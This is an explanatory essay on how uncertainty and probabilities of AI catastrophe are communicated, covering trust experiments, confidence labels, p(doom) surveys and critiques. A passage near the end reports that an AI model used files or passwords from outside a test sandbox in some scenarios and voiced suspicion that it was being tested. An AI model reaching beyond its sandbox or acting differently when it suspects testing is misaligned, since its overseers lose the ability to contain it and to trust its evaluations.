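Officials often worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people in Britain. Participants read short texts about subjects such as unemployment, migration, global warming and the number of tigers in India. Some saw a single figure, some saw the figure with a range, and others saw it with a statement that it was uncertain and could be higher or lower.

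The table shows the pooled effects relative to reporting a single figure. They are in units of *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| | Range | Sentence in words |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

A fifth experiment involved 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article about unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the figure of 3.9 percent made it seem slightly more uncertain (d = 0.19) but had no significant effect on trust in the number or in the statisticians.

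The results held up during the COVID-19 pandemic. For *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (2023), Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17 percent of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10 to 34 percent lowered trust in the number by 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, and adding a sentence saying the number was uncertain lowered it by 0.26. Only the sentence reduced trust in the source, by 0.12 points. In a second study, with 2,309 people in Britain, some participants read a forecast of 591 deaths a day. Adding a range of 371 to 1,081 had no significant effect on trust in the number or its source.

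Kerr and colleagues cite another, less favourable COVID-19 study, in which forecasting deaths as a range lowered people's trust in scientists generally. In their own experiments, admitting uncertainty never increased trust. They didn't test ratings of evidence, such as "medium confidence". These ratings resemble the sentence that expressed uncertainty in words, because both convey doubt without showing how much the number might change, but readers may treat an official rating differently.

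### Which part of the range people believe

Someone who sees "10 to 50 percent" still has to decide how to weight the values in between. In three experiments published in 2015, the psychologist Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found that people differ widely in the distribution they imagine. People who were better with numbers more often pictured something like a bell curve, and giving a best estimate with the range also made this more common.

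Whether readers see a range as an even spread or a bell curve may not matter for a single decision, because the two have the same average if they share a centre. Readers who favour one end of the range, however, will infer a different average. Later work by Dieckmann's group, cited by van der Bles and colleagues, found that Americans' beliefs about climate change and gun laws influenced the distribution they saw behind an ambiguous range. A minister who dislikes a precaution could therefore favour the low end and conclude that the precaution isn't worth paying for.

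Van der Bles and colleagues found little sign of such bias in their migration experiment. People who disliked immigration trusted the figures less, but adding a range affected their trust in the same way as everyone else's. The experiment measured trust, not which values people thought most probable, so it doesn't contradict Dieckmann's result. Participants also saw a central figure, which gave them less freedom to choose which value to treat as most probable.

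Readers may also overlook the width of a range. In one of the online experiments, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around an estimate of 1,484,000 unemployed people. This did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed to readers. Most of them probably didn't know whether 71,000 either way was a lot. The difference between "25 to 35 percent" and "10 to 50 percent" is easier to see, but readers may still notice a range without noticing how wide it is.

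### Three meanings of confidence

In 2002 US intelligence agencies judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its weapons programmes. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that this could have meant a 90 percent probability, or a 60 percent probability on which most analysts agreed. In their 2018 paper on analytic confidence, they separate three things that such a label can express:

- *Reliability of available evidence* is how far an estimate rests on facts about the case instead of prior assumptions.
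- *Range of reasonable opinion* is how widely sensible people could differ about the estimate.
- *Responsiveness to new information* is how far further work could move it in the time available.

Friedman and Zeckhauser give the example of a reactor that Syria was building in 2007. The CIA's director, Michael Hayden, was sure that it belonged to a weapons programme but could find no other parts of one, so he told President Bush that he had "low confidence" in the judgement. Bush decided not to attack. Only the probability matters in standard decision theory, but Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a government also has to justify the harm it does, and that a strong prior assumption is a poor justification.

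Friedman and Zeckhauser tested whether officials respond to differences in how analysts describe their confidence in an estimate. They gave three scenarios to 223 students at the National War College, most of them mid-career military officers. In one scenario, analysts put the chance that hostages were in a certain compound at 60 or 75 percent. The scenario also said whether the analysts had much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether more investigation could substantially change their estimate. Friedman and Zeckhauser varied each of these elements at random.

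All three kinds of confidence affected the officials' answers. Responsiveness had at least twice as much influence on their wish to gather more information as on their other answers, which is what the theory recommends. The table gives average support for waiting on a seven-point scale:

| | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts largely agree | 5.19 | 4.31 |

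Disagreement among the analysts raised support for waiting by 0.70 points when the estimate probably wouldn't change, but made no significant difference when it could. Waiting achieves nothing if more work can't change the estimate. The officials may have thought it still could, or may have wanted the analysts to resolve their differences first.

In a second experiment, 1,000 online participants each answered 10 questions about politics, such as whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election. They gave a probability and then rated all three kinds of confidence from 1 to 5. The three ratings were identical in only 17 percent of cases, and the highest and lowest were at least three points apart in a quarter of them. The differences were systematic. On the Clinton question, for example, people tended to report plenty of reliable evidence and little chance of changing their minds, but also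 a lot of room for reasonable disagreement.

So people without training can tell the three ideas apart. The experiment didn't check whether the estimates people called stable stayed stable, so it doesn't show that their ratings of responsiveness were accurate.

### Numbers in place of words

Another common worry is that exact numbers make a guess look scientific and encourage leaders to act rashly. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, gave people scenarios that used either words, such as "very likely", or numbers, such as "80 percent". The numbers made people more cautious or had no clear effect:

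| Sample | Change in support for acting, seven-point scale |
|---|---|
| 208 officials at the National War College | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 199 officials at Air University | −0.81 |
| 1,458 online participants | −0.45 |

At Air University, support for delaying the decision also rose from 3.14 to 4.11.

Part of this caution may come from how the words were converted into numbers. In the hostage scenario used at Air University, "unlikely" harm to civilians became a 35 percent chance, but an older review that Friedman and colleagues cite elsewhere in the paper found that people usually take "unlikely" to mean about 16 percent. The same review puts "likely" at 69 percent and "very likely" at 85 percent, while the scenario used 65 and 80 percent. Multiplying each pair gives the mission a 59 percent chance of success in words and 52 percent in numbers. Officials who saw numbers may have been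 reacting to a mission with a lower chance of success and a higher risk to civilians.

Numbers caused more problems in a second experiment, in which participants made the estimates themselves. They answered 35 questions about world affairs using either percentages or seven verbal terms. The average error, measured by the Brier score, was 14 percent higher with percentages than with words among the War College officials and 11 percent higher among the online participants, because people who used percentages chose extreme values more often. The gap shrank to 6 and 4 percent when the researchers scored the words by their usual meanings, and it was not significant among the more accurate half of each sample.

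*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), a study of about 2,000 national security officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced this overconfidence.

### Very small probabilities

None of these experiments asked people to interpret a stated probability of one in a thousand or less. The IPCC sentence about the Atlantic circulation comes closest to describing a catastrophe, and "very unlikely" is the lowest term that Budescu and his colleagues tested. The officials' scenarios used much higher probabilities, mostly between 35 and 80 percent.

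Readers tend to interpret probability terms as closer to 50 percent than the writer intended, which could do more damage with rare events. If scientists write "very likely" for a probability of 95 percent and a minister takes it to mean 85, she underestimates it by about a tenth. If they write "very unlikely" for a risk of one in a thousand and she takes it to mean 15 percent, she overestimates the expected loss by a factor of 150. Reports also usually describe a remote catastrophe with some form of "unlikely". Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011) reanalysed the Illinois data in *Never Say “Not”* and found that such negative phrasing made people's interpretations worse.

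*Verbal probabilities*, a study of words used to express probability, notes earlier findings that people interpret these words differently depending on how severe or memorable the consequences are. Readers may therefore take "very unlikely" to mean one probability for a heat wave and another for human extinction.

The experiments on trust mostly concerned measurable quantities. Older research on environmental health risks is closer to the case of a feared disaster, and its results are more mixed. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, between 25 and 49 percent of participants took a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8 and 20 percent took it as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. AI Impacts' *Paper Summary* of the work by van der Bles and colleagues notes that they didn't study numbers attached to beliefs. A range for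 p(doom) is such a number, and readers who accept a margin of error around an unemployment rate may be less willing to accept one around a personal judgement.

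## Published ranges for the risk of AI catastrophe

AI researchers are often asked for their p(doom), and some give a range. They seldom specify what kind of range they mean, but readers can usually rule out some kinds from the wording.

### Four people's figures

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has given a 10 to 25 percent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" (quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). The range is probably a rough credence, since Amodei was giving his own view and didn't tie either end to a policy. A minister who would act on a 5 percent risk can use the range as it stands, but one with a threshold of 20 percent would have to ask him for a best guess.

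*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate as 10 to 20 percent, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists it as 50 percent. Hinton has said that the higher figure is his own judgement and that the lower range allows for colleagues who are less worried. Someone relying on his advice alone should therefore use the lower range, but someone averaging the views of many researchers should use 50 percent, because the lower range already includes some of the other researchers' opinions, which would then be counted twice.

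In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". This range has a lower bound but no upper bound. It supports precautions that are justified at a risk of 10 percent or less, but doesn't settle whether to take those justified only at a higher risk. Readers can easily overlook both the "more than" and the time frame. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the sentence correctly but then describes it as a one in ten chance and later as a forecast for 2030. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also gave only a lower bound, "at least a 10% chance", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

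The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks raised his estimate from 20 percent in 2021 to 80 percent in 2023. A list that gives only his latest figure omits this change. He may never have held a range of "20 to 80 percent" at any one time, though it would fairly summarize his views over those years. By the averaging rule for expected revisions, someone at 20 percent can give at most a one in four chance of later reaching 80.

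### One person's doubt and a group's disagreement

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) separated each expert's own uncertainty from the disagreement between experts in forecasts about AI. Across all their questions, each source accounted for roughly half of the total variation. A report that showed only the spread of the experts' best guesses would leave out about half of the uncertainty.

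The spread of estimates across forecasters and the uncertainty each forecaster reports can move in opposite directions. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability of an AI catastrophe and a 90 percent interval around it. The middle 90 percent of their estimates ran from 3.5 to 15.8 percent. Newer models' estimates were closer together than older models' estimates, but the upper ends of their intervals were higher. Kauk doubts that the agreement reflects independent judgement, since the models have probably learned from the same published polls. The narrow spread is not evidence that the risk is well known.

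Human forecasters disagree far more. In the 2022 tournament, the highest superforecaster estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. The AI experts' estimates for 2030 ran from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10, according to titotal's *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. The blogger contrasts this with guessing the population of Tanzania, where even someone who knows little about the country can rule out 20 billion people or a few hundred. No such limits apply to the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

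The wording of the question also affects people's estimates. When the tournament's organisers asked members of the public for a percentage, the median answer for extinction from AI was 2 percent. They then gave people examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for the risk as "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. titotal thinks people anchored on the kind of number each format suggests. Misplaced humility may also raise estimates. Someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes may think 5 percent is a modest guess for the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years, although the scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

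Much of the spread in estimates that span many orders of magnitude makes almost no difference to a listener who averages them. Replacing every estimate below 0.01 percent with zero would lower the average by less than 0.01 percentage points. Disagreement among the people who give 1, 10 or 50 percent is what affects the listener's decision.

### Why the mean and the median are so far apart

In 2023 a large survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The 1,321 researchers who answered this question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. (The mean of 14.4 percent that many articles quote comes from another version of the question, which asked about the next 100 years.) A minister who had decided to act if the risk was above 10 percent would act if given the mean but not if given the median.

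The two figures do reveal something about the answers. Nobody in the lower half gave more than 5 percent, so that half contributes at most 2.5 points to the mean. The upper half must supply the other 13.7, which means that its members gave 27 percent or more on average. But very different groups of 100 people could produce the same two figures:

| Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 75 people say 5 percent and 25 say 50 | 5 percent | 16.25 percent |
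| 88 people say 5 percent and 12 say 98 | 5 percent | 16.16 percent |

In the top row, a quarter of the group sees roughly even odds of catastrophe. In the other row, a small minority of 12 people is almost certain of it, and a minister might want to know whether they have special knowledge or misread the question. The real answers are closer to the top row at the high end. Kauk reports that the middle 90 percent of them ran from 0 to 70 percent, so no more than about 5 percent of the researchers can have given an answer above 70 percent.

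The mean is the right summary for someone who thinks each researcher is equally likely to be right. The median shows what a typical respondent thinks, and a few extreme answers can't easily shift it. A reader who has the full distribution can calculate either one, or discount the answers she distrusts.

She may also distrust the survey itself. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the survey framed the question. People who worry about AI may also be more willing to fill in a questionnaire about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an extreme case of such selection. Before a public event at Harvard about AI risk, the audience's mean answer to nearly the same question was 50.5 percent.

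### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The newest surveys differ in what they count as a catastrophe, and some ask for probabilities under different scenarios. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of its expert panel from May and June 2026. It defines a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years:

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
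|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08 percent | 1 percent |
| By 2050 | 1 percent | 5 percent |
| By 2100 | 2 percent | 10 percent |

The estimates for 2100 range from 2 percent if AI progresses slowly to 10 percent if it progresses rapidly, so combining them requires a forecast of how fast AI will progress. A reader who gives rapid progress a 25 percent chance and slow progress a 75 percent chance gets about 4 percent. It is less safe to conclude that a government could cut the risk from 10 to 2 percent by slowing AI down. Progress might be slow because the technology turns out to be hard, and a world where a law holds back powerful methods could be more dangerous than one where those methods are hard to develop.

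The same experts gave a 62 percent probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in three rounds, seeing their peers' reasoning before revising their answers. They gave 18 of the 24 more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue. These estimates are far higher than the panel's 0.08 to 1 percent, but they count a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe. Many risk frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, but whether AI exceeds that threshold depends largely on how catastrophe is defined.

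The results also depend on who is surveyed. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting of leaders in the study of existential risk gave a median probability of 25 percent and a mean of 34 percent for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The middle half of their answers ranged from 14 to 50 percent. Most had presumably joined the field because they already thought the risk was high.

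Survey organisers can also misread their own results. In *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute says it corrected an early report on its panel after titotal pointed out a problem with one question. Panellists had been predicting how people would later judge the pace of AI progress, not giving a probability for each pace.

A survey can instead ask about the decision directly. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 61 percent of surveyed national security leaders said the chance of AI causing a catastrophe already reached or exceeded their own threshold for continuing to pursue US leadership in AI. This avoids having to convert an estimate into a choice. But a reader with a different threshold can't use the result, because it includes neither the respondents' probabilities nor their thresholds.

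### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimates of this risk. They start from the principle that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In their view, a government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly owes them an explanation, and a forecaster's estimate of 10 percent doesn't count as one. They then look for a method that could justify such an estimate.

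Past frequencies can't provide a probability of AI catastrophe, because there is no group of similar events to count. A theory could take their place, as it partly does for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can use their energy and frequency to estimate how often impacts large enough to threaten civilization occur. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop, so the estimates rest on personal judgement. In the 2022 tournament, the upper quartile of the AI experts' estimates was at least 100 times the lower quartile of the superforecasters'. The participants' written reasons contained the sort of speculation anyone might offer.

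Narayanan and Kapoor use an imaginary example to argue that a good record on other questions may not show whether a forecaster overestimates very rare events. Two forecasters always know the true probability of an event, but one of them never gives a forecast below 1 percent and so greatly overestimates very rare events. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts from each to show the difference with one common scoring rule, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

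Those totals assume that the two people forecast different events, so luck outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 events would be enough with either rule. Only about 1,000 of these would have a true probability below 1 percent, and the others add nothing to the comparison. A large tournament devoted to rare events could therefore detect this kind of exaggeration. The study of rounding by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, which used forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, covered only 380 questions.

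Even a good record on rare events might not carry over to AI. The tournament's organisers have checked 38 of its short-term questions, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Among the experts, accuracy on these questions had no meaningful relationship to their long-term estimates of risk, so track records don't yet show which group's forecasts for 2100 are more reliable.

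Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge reasons why the estimates could be too low, but set them aside because the people asking for restrictions rely on high estimates. They also warn that when billions of lives are at stake, even a 1 percent risk seems to justify drastic measures, so an unsupported estimate can do a lot of harm.

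The main reply is that a government can't avoid assuming something about the risk. If a catastrophe would cost 100 and a precaution costs 20, a minister who declines the precaution acts as if the probability were below 20 percent, even if she has never written a number down. One reader of the essay made a similar point about Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. If nobody can estimate that risk, the reader argued, it is hard to see how they know this.

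Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the burden of proof belongs to whoever wants to limit freedom, so doing nothing needs no estimate. This is a coherent rule for governing, but it means accepting an unknown risk of catastrophe to avoid a restriction that might prove unjustified. They also recommend policies that help across a range of possible risks, including a negligible one. This advice is easier to accept, and such policies need no exact probability. A reader would also want the policies to help if the risk is high. If the only policies that help in both cases are too weak to prevent a catastrophe, the government again has to judge how likely one is.

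### Does p(doom) carry more than one bit?

Some people who are very worried about AI also dislike being asked for a probability of doom. One of them calls p(doom) a "dumb meme" and complains that nobody agrees on what "doom" means. Someone might expect AI to kill 99.999 percent of humanity and still give a probability near zero, because some people would survive. Another person might give a low figure because they expect governments to slow AI down in time. A listener could take that figure as a reason not to bother slowing AI down, which would make a slowdown less likely.

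This critic would rather ask people what has changed their minds. Suppose a pessimist once gave odds of 99 to 1 on extinction and now gives 9 to 1. His p(doom) is still high, at 90 percent, but he has seen evidence that he thinks favours survival by a factor of 11. A listener who started out more hopeful would learn more from that evidence than from the 90 percent.

The host of Doom Debates, an online show that asks its guests for their p(doom), concedes part of this. If everyone's answer were between 10 and 90 percent, he would consider it a waste of time to argue over 30 or 70. But more than a third of his guests reject the question or give a figure far outside that range, such as 0.1 percent. He estimates that the answer carries about one *bit*, the amount of information in a yes-or-no answer when both are equally likely. That is about right, since the answer to a question that splits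 people one-third to two-thirds carries 0.92 bits. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy analyst Dean Ball, their disagreement about policy made much more sense to the host once he heard that Tegmark's figure was above 90 percent and Ball's was below 0.1 percent.

*In partial defence of p(doom)* similarly uses the figure to decide what to discuss next. If an employee of an AI company said less than 1 percent, the author would talk about whether the danger is real. If the employee said 80 percent, the conversation would be about what people in that job should do.

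Knowing only whether someone's estimate falls between 10 and 90 percent is enough to start a conversation but often too little for a decision. The host is right that the lower boundary matters most, because moving from 0.1 to 10 percent multiplies the expected loss by 100, while moving from 10 to 90 percent multiplies it by only 9. But a minister who would act at 20 percent can't use an adviser's answer of "between 10 and 90." Her decision depends on distinctions the host would find tedious, such as whether the risk is 15 or 30 percent.

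Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* raises the more basic objection that no outcome could show a 30 percent estimate of extinction risk to be mistaken, since survival was the likelier result and extinction would leave nobody to check. The essay contrasts such estimates with a figure from the merchant John Graunt, who used London's parish records in 1662 to calculate how many children died before the age of six. Anyone could compare it with the next year's records.

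But a single outcome can be some evidence about a forecast without refuting it, as an election result is for a 30 percent forecast. Suppose one person gives a 50 percent chance of extinction within a decade and another gives 0.1 percent. If humanity survives the decade, a listener should double the odds that the second person had the better view. If the forecasts were 10 and 0.1 percent, survival would raise those odds by only about a ninth. The essay is therefore nearly right about moderate forecasts and those that run to 2100, but too harsh on people who predict that doom is both probable and near.

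Cosmos Institute also disputes the claim that a poor estimate is better than none when dividing money, pointing out that governments prepare for pandemics without agreeing on the probability of the next one. They pay for several approaches at once, start with cheap measures they can reverse, and set levels of observed harm that would trigger more action. This advice is sensible, and much of it follows from the value of waiting for evidence. But it doesn't settle how much a government should spend in total, or what to do about an expensive measure that must be taken before any harm is visible.

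### Ratings in words and models of misuse

AI developers rarely publish a p(doom) for their products and more often rate particular risks in words. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its model Claude Mythos 5.2 as "low", as Help Net Security reported that month. In tests inside a deliberately weakened *sandbox*, a closed-off computer environment, the model used files or passwords from outside it in 3.1 percent of scenarios, against 39 percent for the earlier Mythos 5. The model also voiced suspicion that it was being tested, and did so more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

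A regulator can learn a good deal from those test results, but she can't compare "low" with a threshold. She also can't tell from the word how risks add up. If "low" covered anything up to 1 percent per model, ten models at the top of that range would have a combined risk of almost 10 percent, assuming their risks were independent. Individual researchers also describe risk without numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The phrase makes his concern clear, but one reader may take it to mean 2 percent and another 40 percent.

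Narrower questions are easier to put numbers on. Biologists and biosecurity specialists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expect the abilities of language models to increase biological risk in the near term. Quantitative models of AI misuse divide an attack into factors and use Monte Carlo simulation to combine experts' distributions for each factor.

Suppose such a model covers attacks on hospital computers. Either 5 or 35 groups will attempt an attack each year, and each has a 1 percent chance of success without AI. Experts think AI might leave that chance unchanged, double it or multiply it by ten. If the possibilities for each input are equally likely, and the number of groups is independent of AI's effect, the expected number of successful attacks ranges from 0.05 to 3.5 a year, with an average of 0.87. Without AI, the average would be 0.2. An analyst who used the average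 number of groups but the median effect of AI would get 0.4, less than half the correct average of 0.87.

The hospitals can use the whole distribution to decide whether a study is worth paying for before they buy a safeguard. Suppose each successful attack costs $10 million, and a safeguard costing $3 million a year would halve every group's chance of success. On average it prevents $4.3 million of damage a year, so it is worth buying. But it prevents only $1 million if AI leaves the chance unchanged and $2 million if AI doubles it, compared with $10 million if AI multiplies it by ten. A study that revealed which of these is true before the hospitals bought the safeguard would raise their expected gain from $1.3 million to $2.3 million a year. The study is therefore worth up to $1 million, which the hospitals could not have calculated from the average of 0.87 attacks alone.

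These models share the weaknesses of other chains. They can leave out a method of attack, as the reactor study underestimated tsunamis, and mixing different experts' answers at random can lower the average, as it did in Bates's survey on AI risk. But their predictions can be checked against the successful attacks that hospitals record every year. If the model predicts 0.87 successful attacks in a year and hospitals suffer five, the analysts will soon know that something is wrong with it.
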